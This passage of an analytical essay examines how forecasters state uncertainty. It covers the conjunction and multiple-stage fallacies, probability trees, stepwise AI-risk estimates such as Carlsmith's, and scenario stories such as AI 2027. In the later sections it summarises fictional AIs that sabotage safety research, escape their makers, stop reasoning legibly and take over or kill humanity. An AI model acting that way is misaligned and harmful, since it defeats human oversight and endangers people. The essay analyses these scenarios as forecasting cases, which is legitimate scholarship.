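Past energy forecasts show that experts are often overconfident. The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making compared forecasts of US energy use in 2000, made between 1960 and 1980, with actual use. Even the forecasts that gave fairly wide ranges missed the true figure. But these were mainly numerical forecasts, so they do not show that storylines made the forecasters more confident. Morgan and Keith based that claim on psychological research such as Tversky and Kahneman's. The evidence that scenarios narrow people's ranges is mixed, since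 Schoemaker's students gave wider ranges after working with scenarios.

Much of the detail also went unused. According to Morgan, most climate modelers needed only a set of plausible emissions paths and ignored nearly everything else in the storylines. The extra detail could have misled readers, few of whom needed it.

Morgan and Keith's main alternative is a bounding analysis. Analysts list everything that could make a quantity high and everything that could make it low, then repeatedly criticize and revise both lists. Morgan's former student Vanessa Schweizer did this for US electricity demand in 2050. The high case assumed that the economy would grow 3.3% a year for 40 years, to about 3.7 times its original size, and the low case assumed 1.8% a year, which would roughly double it. Schweizer then varied the assumed electricity use per dollar of output and added rough estimates for electric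 cars, air conditioning, desalination and other uses.

A bounding analysis itemizes both sides, which should partly offset the effect of detail that support theory predicts. But Schweizer's bounds had no probabilities either. Morgan describes them as plausible limits, much as a planner would. Bounding analysis therefore reduces the influence of any one story but does not establish how likely each outcome is.

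Another approach is to work backwards from a decision. Morgan gives the example of a port operator building piers that stand two meters above the water. The operator needs to know if several experts see more than a 5% chance that the sea will make the piers useless, but it hardly matters whether the best estimate of sea level rise is 0.3 or 0.5 meters. An analyst who starts from that outcome can see which probability to ask for and doesn't need a full scenario for the century. Morgan admits that most people find this hard. When Morgan and others urged the approach on the groups preparing a national climate assessment in 2000, those without much experience of analysis were uncomfortable with it.

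### How people use the word "plausible"

The planners' first premise is that people treat plausibility differently from probability. Derbyshire and colleagues tested this in their experiment, which asked 264 graduates about COVID-19 deaths and house prices. If asking for "plausible" values frees people from thinking about what is likely, those values should be more extreme than "probable" ones.

The table shows how much wider the ranges were for one word than for another, in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

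| Comparison | COVID-19 deaths | House prices |
|---|---|---|
| "Plausible" wider than "probable" | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| "Surprising" wider than "plausible" | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| "Surprising" wider than "probable" | 0.33 | 0.85 |

The difference between "plausible" and "probable" was small for both quantities. The difference for house prices was statistically significant, but it came entirely from the simple diagrams. The test was also one-sided, which means it looked only for a difference in the predicted direction, and an ordinary two-sided test would not have found the result significant. Derbyshire and colleagues conclude that asking for plausible outcomes does little to broaden people's thinking, and recommend asking for surprising ones instead.

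That recommendation has firm support only for house prices. For deaths, the difference between "surprising" and "plausible" would also not be significant in a two-sided test, and a few enormous answers strongly affected the averages. With the complex diagrams, the average range for deaths was slightly narrower for "surprising" than for "plausible" (about 10,100 compared with 10,700).

The experiment does not show that "plausible" and "probable" mean the same to people. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect medium-sized effects, so they could easily have missed a small one. They also asked participants how well 11 statements matched the word they had been given. Participants given "plausible" or "probable" distinguished the two ideas fairly well, associating plausibility with a compelling story and probability with being likely to happen. Only the group given "surprising" merged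 the two. People may therefore understand the difference but ignore it when they have to produce a number.

The study also tested only the fourth stage of the planners' method, in which people choose extreme values. Participants worked alone online for about 20 minutes, while a real exercise can take a group of experts several days. They did not read a finished story or estimate its probability, so the results cannot show whether readers of scenarios commit the conjunction fallacy. The results do weaken the planners' reply to that objection, because if people answer questions about plausibility much as they answer questions about probability, calling a story plausible may not stop them from treating it as probable.

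### Storytellers and underwriters

A possible compromise is to have planners write scenarios without probabilities and let other people assign them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for catastrophes caused by advanced AI. Analysts cannot give a probability to a disaster that nobody has thought of, and past disasters are a poor guide to new technology. Several groups have already written AI scenarios, such as *AI 2027*, but Carpenter and colleagues want a permanent institution to keep producing and assessing them.

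In their plan, an agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe and sends it to underwriters, who assess risks for insurers. The underwriters estimate how likely the event is over a given period and how much damage it would do. They also update their estimates for disasters that have happened. The agency combines all these figures, publishes them with the story, and starts again with a new story.

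The model for this is the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. In one data request, it asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular day. No such attack had ever happened. But the insurers had to estimate only the losses, so the program is not a precedent for asking underwriters how likely an invented event is.

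Carpenter and colleagues worry that a regulator might greatly overestimate the chance of a catastrophe and delay a useful technology. They expect underwriting to limit the weight people give to elaborate but implausible stories, and they want the underwriters to be independent of the writers. Koehler's work on explanation suggests why the writers should not set the probabilities themselves, since people who explain how something could happen become more confident that it will.

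They want rich detail for two reasons. Underwriters need to know where an attack happens and how it spreads before they can estimate the damage. A good story should identify an earlier decision that could have prevented the catastrophe, so that policymakers can see where they might intervene. Both reasons call for detail about causes and consequences. An exact date or street corner may help with estimating losses, but it makes the literal story extremely improbable. The underwriters would have to know whether they were judging the probability of that exact attack or of any attack like it.

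The support for this plan is a mathematical model. The expected yearly loss from a type of catastrophe is its frequency, λ, multiplied by the average damage, ξ. An analyst who never imagines new disasters may still notice some share of this risk, π, and so underestimates the expected loss by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

Suppose underwriters give a catastrophe a 1% chance each year and expect it to cause $50 billion of damage. The expected loss is $500 million a year. If the unimaginative analyst notices only 20% of the risk, their estimate will be $400 million too low.

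This calculation measures accuracy against the underwriters' own estimates, so it can't show whether those estimates are too high. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an imagined catastrophe provides no "reality check", and they allow for mistakes in the estimated damage, but they assume these mistakes average out to zero. The conjunction fallacy would tend to push the estimated probabilities up, so those errors would not cancel out. The model also adds the losses from every category of imagined catastrophe, so a small exaggeration in each could become a large one in the total.

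Nobody has yet tried the plan with real underwriters and AI scenarios. Keeping the underwriters apart from the writers would protect them from the effects of inventing the story, but reading it could still affect their estimates. To check for this, the agency could ask a second group of underwriters who had not read the story how likely the same outcome is by any route, then compare the two groups' answers.

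## Assigning probabilities to each step and the opposite error

An author can assign a probability to each step of a scenario as well as to the whole. The usual tool is a probability tree, a diagram that shows the conditional probability of each branch. By the chain rule, multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path. Adding the probabilities of all the paths that lead to the same outcome gives the probability of that outcome.

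In an invented scenario, a city has a tram line by 2035. The council chooses a route, voters accept a new tax, the national government matches the money, a court dismisses a lawsuit from landowners, the builders find no serious problems underground, and the line opens on schedule in 2033. If each of these six steps is 80% likely given the ones before, the probability that all six happen is 0.8⁶, or about 26%.

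Events therefore leave the path 74% of the time, but the city may still get its trams. If voters reject the tax, the council could borrow the money, and if the builders hit an old sewer, the line could open a year late. Suppose there is a tram line by 2035 in 30% of the cases where the told path fails. The chance of the outcome is then

P(outcome) = 0.26 + 0.30 × 0.74 ≈ 0.48

The table shows what happens if each step is a little more or less likely and the 30% stays the same.

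| Probability of each step | The told path | A tram line by 2035, by any route |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12% | 38% |
| 80% | 26% | 48% |
| 90% | 53% | 67% |

A low probability for a scenario does not imply a low probability for its outcome. Someone who dismisses the tram line because its scenario has only a 26% chance is ignoring almost half of the probability that it opens. Changing the probability of every step by 10 percentage points also roughly halves or doubles the scenario's probability. The outcome's probability changes less, but it depends on the 30%, which is often the hardest number to estimate because it covers all the futures the author did not write.

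### Yudkowsky's essays on futurists

The conjunction fallacy reached writers on AI partly through Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity. In his September 2007 essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, he retold Tversky and Kahneman's experiments on Bill, the dice and the Istanbul forecasters, and ended by asking readers about their favorite futurist: "How many details do they tack onto their amazing, futuristic predictions?" One reader named Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had forecast human-level AI by 2029, and trusted his predictions up to that year much less than his earlier ones.

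Two companion essays, *Burdensome Details* and *Conjunction Controversy*, appeared the same month. People were still linking to the original 18 years later, for example in a 2025 discussion of predictions about AI in 2027.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016) describes the opposite mistake, in which someone lists many stages on the way to an outcome, multiplies their probabilities and gets a number that is far too small. He had first called it the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". His main example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of becoming the Republican presidential candidate. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies to 1.6%.

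By March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, put it at 74%. Yudkowsky blames three errors for estimates of this kind:

- People multiply stand-alone probabilities instead of conditional ones. Even those who know better find it hard to imagine how much their views would change if the early stages really happened.
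- They leave out other ways to reach the outcome, although Yudkowsky doesn't think this mattered much in Silver's case.
- They avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so each extra stage lowers the result. Someone who wants a low number can simply add more stages.

A hypothetical model shows how large the first error can be. Suppose a candidate has a 10% chance of being strong and a 90% chance of being weak. A strong candidate has a 95% chance of passing each stage, and a weak candidate has a 45% chance. The overall chance of passing the first stage is therefore 50%. Each success makes it more likely that the candidate is strong, so the chance of passing each later stage, given success so far, rises.

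| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing, given the earlier successes | 50% | 55% | 62% | 71% | 79% | 86% |

These probabilities multiply to 8%, about five times the 1.6% from using 50% for every step. After four successes, the chance of passing the last two is 68%, close to the markets' probability for Trump.

Trump's nomination does not by itself prove that 2% was a bad forecast. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence that the later stages should have had higher probabilities. But it comes from one campaign, and by March the bettors knew both that Trump had won and how.

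A 90% chance at one stage and an 80% chance at the other would give roughly the market's 74%. Yudkowsky points out that without a market to support them, such numbers would have sounded overconfident, especially to people who had read about overconfidence. A later version of the text, Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, adds that readers who know about the conjunction fallacy may find these arguments more persuasive. Warning people about the conjunction fallacy can therefore make them more prone to the opposite error.

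Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that people frozen after death would one day live again. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that his probabilities had been conditional all along, as a footnote explained. For example, he had thought the cost of simulating a person's brain was unlikely to be an obstacle, because a society that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He left out alternative routes because he saw no likely ones. He accepted part of the third criticism, because his first version had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure.

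Kaufman also defended the method. Businesses often estimate how many people will become customers by multiplying the completion rates for each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the final rate. But businesses can measure those rates by counting people, and nobody has such counts for cryonics or for most scenarios about new technology.

### Six steps to an AI catastrophe

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the foundation Open Philanthropy, is the best-known stepwise estimate of AI risk. It estimates the chance that AI systems will take power from humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the probability of the same steps. Carlsmith reported their answers the same year in *Superforecasting the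 premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Step, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
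| Some systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 40% |
| **All six, multiplied** | **5%** | **0.2%** |

Carlsmith himself warned about the main dangers of the method, which are that people may not adjust each probability enough for the earlier steps having happened, that the number of steps may affect the answer, and that a catastrophe could happen without all six. For this last reason he would have added a percentage point or two to the 5%. He also tried low and high values for each step, and the product ranged from about 1% to 40%. By May 2022 his estimate had risen above 10%.

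In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the AI researcher Nate Soares thought even this approach was too optimistic about the danger. He wrote that people who try to look reasonably uncertain tend to give each step about 50%. Multiplying the steps then gives about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspected that it came mostly from the format. Carlsmith had also written a three-step version that gave about 5%, but he deliberately kept its numbers consistent with the original, so it was not an independent test.

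The format had a modest effect on Soares's own numbers, which multiplied to 77% with three steps and 69% with all six. These were quick guesses by one person, but the change is in the direction he predicted. The drop is far smaller than his disagreement with Carlsmith, whose six probabilities have a geometric mean of 61%, compared with 94% for Soares's. Both were trying to give conditional probabilities, so most of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 69% comes from different beliefs about AI and about how well governments and companies would respond to danger.

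Carlsmith replied that some claims are true only if many things happen, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Avoiding separate steps would hide how unlikely this is. If a hidden factor links several steps, he argued, the author should make it a step of its own. Silver could have asked how likely Trump was to be a very effective campaigner, and then how likely he was to win if he was one and if he wasn't.

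Soares also recommended listing what humanity would need in order to survive. In his example, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a careful research culture. If their chances are 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith objected that people might survive without all three. Critics make the same objection to stepwise arguments for a low risk. Still, writing a list for each outcome makes it easier to notice when a probability is low because of which outcome was made to depend on every step. Support theory gives a similar reason for unpacking both sides of a question.

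The superforecasters' median for the whole argument was 1%, five times the 0.2% that results from multiplying their medians for the separate steps. This gap is only weak evidence that the stepwise format pushed their answers down, because a product of medians need not equal the median of the products, even if every forecaster is consistent. A habit of giving middling probabilities doesn't explain their low total, because they gave one step only 5%. Carlsmith wrote that their views had moved him only slightly. He thought the last step was partly a question of ethics, on which forecasting skill might not help much.

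### Ten steps to transformative AI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, applied the same method to a different question. They defined "transformative AGI" as AI that is in wide use and can do nearly all valuable work for no more than a human would cost, about $25 an hour. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of such AI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%.

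| Step by 2043, given the earlier ones | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn new tasks faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one worker | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots are available | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation does not prevent it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
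| War does not prevent it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not prevent it | 90% |
| Economic depression does not prevent it | 95% |
| **All ten, multiplied** | **0.4%** |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected to be accused of the multiple-stage fallacy. They conceded that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low answer, and then asked whether theirs was fair. They argued that their steps allow for alternative routes because the steps are general and do not assume a particular kind of algorithm. They also gave examples of how the earlier steps had changed their later numbers. For example, they expected companies to build chip factories and power plants much faster in a world on its way to transformative AI than they otherwise would.

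Some of these adjustments lowered the overall probability, on the reasoning that rapid progress in AI would make strict regulation and war more likely, because governments would feel threatened. Success at one step can therefore make the next less likely, whereas the usual account of the multiple-stage fallacy assumes it makes the next more likely.

So Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did not forget to use conditional probabilities. A critic can still argue that their values are wrong. For example, if people had invented algorithms for AI this capable, the AI might help design better chips and software, and the 16% for low running costs would look too low. They considered this and doubted that AI could speed up hardware much, because energy efficiency is close to physical limits. Calling their estimate a fallacy does not settle this disagreement, which is about semiconductors and research.

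The number of steps also matters. The geometric mean of their ten probabilities is 58%, close to Carlsmith's 61%, but ten steps at 61% would multiply to 0.7%, compared with 5% for six. For the product of ten steps to reach even 10%, their geometric mean would have to be 79%. The two estimates answer different questions, so the gap does not show that either is wrong, but it does raise the question of whether each of the ten steps is a separate obstacle.

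Both estimates reflect what people believed at the time. AI has advanced quickly since 2023, and by December 2026 models could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The two steps about software now look more likely than they did. Even if both were certain, the other eight probabilities would multiply to only 1.7%, although such progress is a reason to reconsider those eight too. The forecast is still unsettled, because the definition also covers physical work and 2043 is 17 years away.

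### Experiments on breaking a judgment into parts

The conjunction fallacy and the multiple-stage fallacy push estimates in opposite directions, and experiments show that people err in both directions. In Maya Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), people chose between gambles on a single event and gambles on a combination of events. They judged the chance of a combination to be closer to the chances of the separate events than it really was, so they overestimated the chance that several events would all happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

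In the tram line example, a reader can overestimate the chance of one detailed path and also underestimate the chance that the line gets built at all. Six steps at 80% each give the whole path a 26% chance, but someone who has just read them may guess well over that. If there are six independent ways for a city to get a tram line, each with a 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%, but people who stay close to the 20% will guess much less.

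In experiments reported in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013), people still overestimated the probability of combined events after gaining more experience with the separate events. They overestimated it less when memory aids displayed the separate probabilities. This gives some support to printing a probability beside each step, at least for readers who then try to combine them.

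It is less clear that multiplying the probabilities produces better forecasts. In *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability forecasts* (Wright, Saunders and Ayton, 1988), 36 people forecast real events, including combinations of events. The probabilities of combinations calculated from their separate and conditional estimates were no better calibrated than their direct estimates.

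A different kind of decomposition worked better in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996). Graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or by way of a related event. To judge whether a city has over a million people, for instance, someone might first consider whether it is a capital. With A for the answer and B for the related event, the calculation is

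P(A) = P(B) × P(A | B) + P(not B) × P(A | not B)

The calculated answers were more accurate than the direct ones, and they changed less when students took the test again. The method seems to work because random errors partly cancel out and it produces fewer extreme answers. It also includes both branches, as the tram calculation does when it adds the 30%. The product for a single path leaves out the second half of the formula, so the experiment supports complete trees more than long chains of steps. General knowledge questions are also easier to check, and perhaps easier to judge, than questions about the next decade.

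Research on estimating quantities suggests that decomposition can reduce accuracy when the quantity is small. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) had 280 people estimate ten figures, either directly or by estimating component quantities and multiplying them. For the number of car accidents in the US each year, direct estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 93, and decomposed ones by a factor of 1.9. For the number of Argentine immigrants to the US, decomposition raised the typical error from a factor of 4.9 to 47. Decomposition improved accuracy for five of the six figures in the millions or higher and reduced it for three of the four small ones.

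The immigrant question went badly because people were as unsure about the parts as about the whole. Errors in the same direction also multiply. As MacGregor and Armstrong point out, two parts that are each 20% too high make their product 44% too high. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a review of the method, also warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors. In the tram example, someone who gives every step 72% instead of 80% will put the path at 14% instead of 26%. These studies concerned quantities, not the probabilities of events, but a cautious forecaster who lowers the probability of every step will make the same kind of error.

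### When branch probabilities help

Branch probabilities are most useful when the author knows more about the steps than about the whole. A planner may find records of how often voters accept new transport taxes and how often tram lines open late, but few cases that resemble the entire story. Branch probabilities also help people see where they disagree. Carlsmith's overall estimate was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%, and their estimates for each step showed that they agreed fairly well on whether people would build powerful AI and differed most on whether it would escape human control.

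An author should also estimate the probability of reaching the ending by any route, both directly and from the tree. If the tree gives the tram line 48% and the author's direct estimate is 70%, one of the numbers needs to change. The author may have left a route out of the tree, or a persuasive story may have made the direct estimate too high. Listing more routes can inflate the total, as it did for Tetlock's experts on Canada, so the probabilities of all the branches at each split must add up to 100%.

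Probabilities add false precision when every step is a guess based on the same general impression. Splitting such a guess into ten parts adds no evidence, even though the final answer looks calculated. Carlsmith found that drawing random values for each step narrowed his range of 1% to 40%, but this method missed some of the ways the steps could be wrong together. Someone who is too optimistic about one step may be too optimistic about all of them. An author who cannot tell whether the steps in the tram story are 70% or 90% likely should therefore give the path a range of 12% to 53% rather than the single figure of 26.2%.

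## How AI scenarios of the 2020s state their uncertainty

AI scenarios rarely include a probability tree. More often, they describe their uncertainty in words, add a second ending, or give forecasts for a few key dates. Whether this helps readers depends partly on where it appears, because few people read every appendix, footnote and blog post that accompanies a scenario.

### A future written one year at a time

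Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) follows AI from 2022 to 2026. In the story, people enjoy talking to chatbots, the United States and China fight over computer chips, and propaganda written with AI helps split the internet into rival political territories. Kokotajlo followed the logic of the chain rule by writing a history of 2022, then writing 2023 as if that history had happened, and continuing in the same way. He pointed out that most storytellers choose an ending first and arrange events to reach it.

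Writing forward removes one source of bias, but it does not make the whole story likely. Before the story began, Kokotajlo admitted that he had made up many details, that he sometimes kept an event he found implausible because he could think of nothing better, and that he "fully expect[ed] the actual world to diverge quickly" from the story.

He claimed only that he knew of no equally detailed story that was clearly more plausible. A very improbable story can meet that standard. If there were 1,000 equally detailed versions of the next five years, the most likely one might have a 1% chance and the others about 0.1% each.

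Kokotajlo gave no probability for the story or for any year in it. He titled another copy, posted under the name kokotajlod, *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*. Only things that can be put in order, such as dates, have a median, so a whole story has none. A reader could take the phrase to mean that events were about as likely as not to go this way.

Kokotajlo had a median date of about 2029 in mind for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a human can, but he did not put the date in the story. In a later note he said that his unfinished chapter for 2027 had AI taking over the world. He thought many readers who expected AGI to be more than 20 years away had found the story about right, without noticing where it was heading. This was his impression, not a survey result. It describes readers who accept each step of a story but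 overlook what the steps imply, a problem that a disclaimer about details would not solve.

### The story of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The story begins a few months later with unreliable AI assistants and follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, as its AI systems get better at coding and then at AI research. China steals one of these systems in February 2027. In March a new system automates coding completely, and by September another, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those OpenBrain intended, and the company's safety researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their work. In October someone leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government officials then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

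The story splits at this decision. As Lifland summarized the endings for AXRP, in the "race" ending the committee carries on, AI systems gradually take over running companies and governments, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI and ends up with systems that share human goals.

The team wrote the race ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. Lifland told AXRP that they also wanted to know what success would require, and worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. They tried to write an ending in which humanity had much more time to make AI safe, but could not find a realistic way to get there, so the hopeful ending depends on luck. The company gains only a few months, and its safety measures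 happen to work.

*AI 2027* gives neither of its endings a probability in the main text leading up to the split, although some summaries say that it gives one to each. It says only that the race ending is based on what seemed most plausible to its authors, and the slowdown ending on what they thought would most likely keep humans in control instead. A careful reader can infer that they consider the race ending more likely, but not whether they would give it 55% or 95%.

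The marked branch point in AI 2027 also comes late, after more than two years of events. The story could have branched earlier, for example over whether the AI systems still reason in English that people can read. In the story they stop doing so, but AI 2027 notes in an explanatory box for March 2027 that if they continued, the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". This possibility could matter as much as the committee's decision, but the narrative offers no second path for it.

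### Why likely steps do not make a likely story

The AI Futures Project says it wrote *AI 2027* by repeatedly asking "what would happen next". It started from the present and wrote one period after another until it reached an ending. It threw out the draft and started over many times. It also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out how a crisis might unfold, and on comments from more than 100 people.

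By the chain rule, a story built from likely steps can still be very unlikely, and it may not even be the most likely story. Suppose a company has a 55% chance of releasing a new AI system and a 45% chance of withholding it. If it releases the system, four reactions are equally likely, at 25% each. If it withholds the system, one reaction has a 90% chance. An author who always picks the most likely next step will write that the company releases the system and one of the four reactions follows, which has a 14% chance. The story in which the company withholds the system and the 90% reaction follows has a 41% chance.

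Always picking the most likely event also produces a future that is too calm. Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. An author who picks the most likely outcome for each month will always leave it out, yet the chance that it happens at least once in the 30 months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027 is about 60%. Lifland and his coauthors therefore tried to include some surprises, and he thought they should probably have included more. But any particular surprise is improbable, so critics can object to it.

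Lifland said the team never defined exactly what they were trying to maximize. On the points they considered most important, such as the timing, the misalignment and the government's involvement, they chose roughly what they thought most likely. They then filled in details they knew were unlikely. For the AI's goals, for example, they listed several hypotheses and used the one they favored, which Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

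### The year in the title

The year 2027 was the authors' modal (single most likely) date for AGI, not their median. The two can be far apart when a distribution has a long tail of later dates, as in the invented example in the table.

| Year AGI arrives | Chance of arriving that year | Chance of arriving by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 16% | 24% |
| 2028 | 14% | 38% |
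| 2029 | 10% | 48% |
| 2030 | 8% | 56% |
| Later | 44%, spread over many years | n/a |

The mode in this example is 2027, but the median is 2030. A forecaster with these beliefs could honestly call 2027 the most likely year while thinking there was a 76% chance that AGI would come later.

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, an early 2026 blog post from the AI Futures Project, gives the authors' real medians. Some are approximate, because the authors reconstructed them from old statements that did not always define AGI the same way.

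| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, when work on the first draft began | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The schedule in *AI 2027* matched Kokotajlo's median when the project began. By publication his median was a year later, but Lifland told AXRP that shifting the whole story to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the story, acknowledged this in his Astral Codex Ten launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, which is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which implies about a 20% chance that AI progresses at least that quickly.

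That is close to a probability annotation, but it describes only the story's pace, and people who went straight to the scenario would not have seen it. Together with Lifland's figure for the AI's goals, it roughly indicates how unlikely the authors considered the full story. By the conjunction rule, the full story's probability is at most 10% or 20%. If the pace and the goals were independent, the chance of both would be 2% to 4%, before counting the theft, the leaked memo or anything else.

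The timeline in AI 2027 also mixes modes and medians. It starts the rapid progress in the year its authors thought most likely, but describes the speed of that progress as "roughly our median guess". During 2027, the story's AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at everything. The authors thought this could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, so it could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. The story gives each month of 2027 its own heading, which suggests far more precision than that range allows.

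Newspapers confused modes with medians after the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model at the end of 2025. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "as opposed to 2027", which compares an old mode with new medians. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder had already been 2030 when *AI 2027* came out, so part of the reported delay had never happened. The AI Futures Project objected to several such articles, but acknowledged that it had not reported the old medians very prominently. In November 2025, more than seven months after publication, it had added a note to the preface of *AI 2027* saying that 2027 was the modal year and that the authors' medians were "somewhat longer".

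The forecast dates have since moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is a system so useful that an AI company would sooner lay off its human programmers than stop using it. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made the forecasts slightly earlier. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed it down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

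These updates state uncertainty much more clearly than the story does. They define each milestone, attach a probability to a date and name the conditions. But the November post is subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", and "after all" could lead readers to think 2027 was the original forecast.

### Warnings inside AI 2027

The preface to *AI 2027* calls the story "our best guess" and "one of many possible futures". It describes the task as impossible and compares it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. But it also says "Our goal is predictive accuracy", so a reader has good reason to treat the story as a forecast. A story can be the best available guess about a long chain of events and still have a tiny chance of being right. The preface does not explain this or give a probability that would make it obvious.

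Two later warnings appear next to the events they concern. After the events of 2026, a box explains why the authors' uncertainty "increases substantially" from that point. Until then they had mainly extended existing trends, but from 2027 the story depends on AI speeding up its own development. At the split in October 2027, another box compares forecasting to guessing the moves of a much better chess player. Readers have to open these boxes to see the explanations, but they can see from the headings alone that the later parts are less certain.

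The placement is worse in the PDF edition, which moves explanatory boxes to appendices. Its preface does warn that "much of this is guesswork", but then describes the authors' research and excellent forecasting record, which may restore much of the confidence the warning removed.

Exact figures also weaken the warnings. By late 2026 in the story, the stock market has risen 30% in a year, OpenBrain has annual revenue of $35 billion, and 10,000 people have joined a protest in Washington. The story gives no range for any of these figures. Some came from the authors' forecasts and others were probably added to make the scene concrete, but a reader cannot easily tell which are which.

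None of these warnings separates the path from the ending by giving the authors' probability of an AI takeover by any route.

### Stories published since AI 2027

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, starts from the claim that the outcome of building superhuman AI is much easier to predict than the way it would come about. The book then illustrates one possible path with a story in which an AI called Sable escapes its makers and eventually destroys humanity. This is the right logical order, because the claim about the outcome does not depend on the story. Readers may still treat the story as evidence, especially if the general argument does not convince them. If they find Sable's path implausible, they may wrongly reject the predicted outcome as well.

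In January 2026 the AI Futures Project began to explore alternatives to the early assumptions of *AI 2027*. In its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two of OpenBrain's rivals are only one month behind, rather than three to nine months as in the original story. The new story also changes what happens after OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned. Readers can see from the two stories together that the opening of *AI 2027* was uncertain, but only if they know the second one exists.

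*AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes how the United States and China could agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every intellectual task. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, superintelligence in the story would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted. The date in the title is not a forecast, but someone who sees only the titles *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* could easily conclude that the authors had pushed their prediction back by 13 years.

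The launch post calls the new story a recommendation and not a prediction, but also "plausible enough to aim for". Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it was good to recommend the right policy even to an audience that would probably not listen. The authors can therefore think the plan unlikely but still worth publishing. The distinction is less clear on the scenario's website, where the short description for search engines and link previews calls it "A detailed forecast and recommendation". In the introduction, Kokotajlo and colleagues also write that in *AI 2027* they "predicted" that the race to build superintelligence would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. This summary omits the earlier warning that the story was only one of many possible futures.

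The chain rule applies to plans as well as predictions, so readers need to know both how likely governments are to adopt a plan and how likely it is to work if they do.

### Government scenario sets

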